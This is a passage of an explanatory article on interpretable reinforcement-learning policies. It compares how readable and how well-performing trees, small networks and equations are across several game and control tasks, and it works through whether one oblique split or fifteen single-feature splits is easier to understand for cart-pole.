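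No single kind of policy balanced readability and return best on every task. On Lunar Lander a small network did best by both measures, and on the Atari game Pong a tree did. None of the small policies could solve Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be, which suggests that the task limits readability at least as much as the choice of model.

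The researchers consider their measures valid partly because the measures agree with earlier user studies, in which people generally found trees easier than equations. But people find it harder to multiply two decimals than to compare them, while a computer does both about as easily, so running time probably makes oblique splits look easier than they are. Neither measure accounts for whether the variables mean anything to the reader. Ringer and Tokic, who count leaves instead, similarly say that a larger tree could be easier to read if its variables are easier to understand. They add that user studies are still needed to find out which measures match human understanding.

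### One slanted split or fifteen straight ones

A single-feature split is almost always easier to read than an oblique one, but whether the whole tree is easier to read depends on how many splits it needs.

The earlier cart-pole node pushes right when 3 × angle + angular velocity is positive. On a plot of angle against angular velocity, the boundary between the two actions is a slanted line, which a tree with single-feature splits can only approximate with steps. For example, the tree can divide the range of angles into eight equal strips and give each strip its own velocity threshold. This takes 15 splits, seven to separate the strips and eight for the thresholds. If the boundary runs from corner to corner of the plot and the states are spread evenly, the tree chooses the wrong action in 1 state out of 32. Halving that error would take 31 splits.

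Following a single decision takes four comparisons in the stepped tree, or one multiplication, one addition and one comparison with the oblique split. Many people would prefer the four comparisons. But to understand the policy from the stepped tree, they would have to notice that its 15 thresholds trace a line, whereas they could read the rule directly from the oblique split: push towards the side the pole is leaning to, unless it is already swinging back fast enough.

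The advantage disappears quickly as variables are added. A weighted sum of eight inputs with eight different weights rarely has such a simple meaning, and a tree with 31 of these sums is even harder to interpret. On MiniGrid, each test concerns the contents of one cell, so there is no slanted boundary to approximate, and oblique splits would add arithmetic without any benefit.

Single-feature trees are therefore a sensible default for tasks where each input matters on its own. For physical control, the fair comparison is between trees with the same return. A single-feature tree may need so many nodes to match the return of an oblique tree with two or three nodes that the oblique tree is easier to understand. None of these studies gave people one tree of each kind with the same return and asked them to predict what the agent would do.
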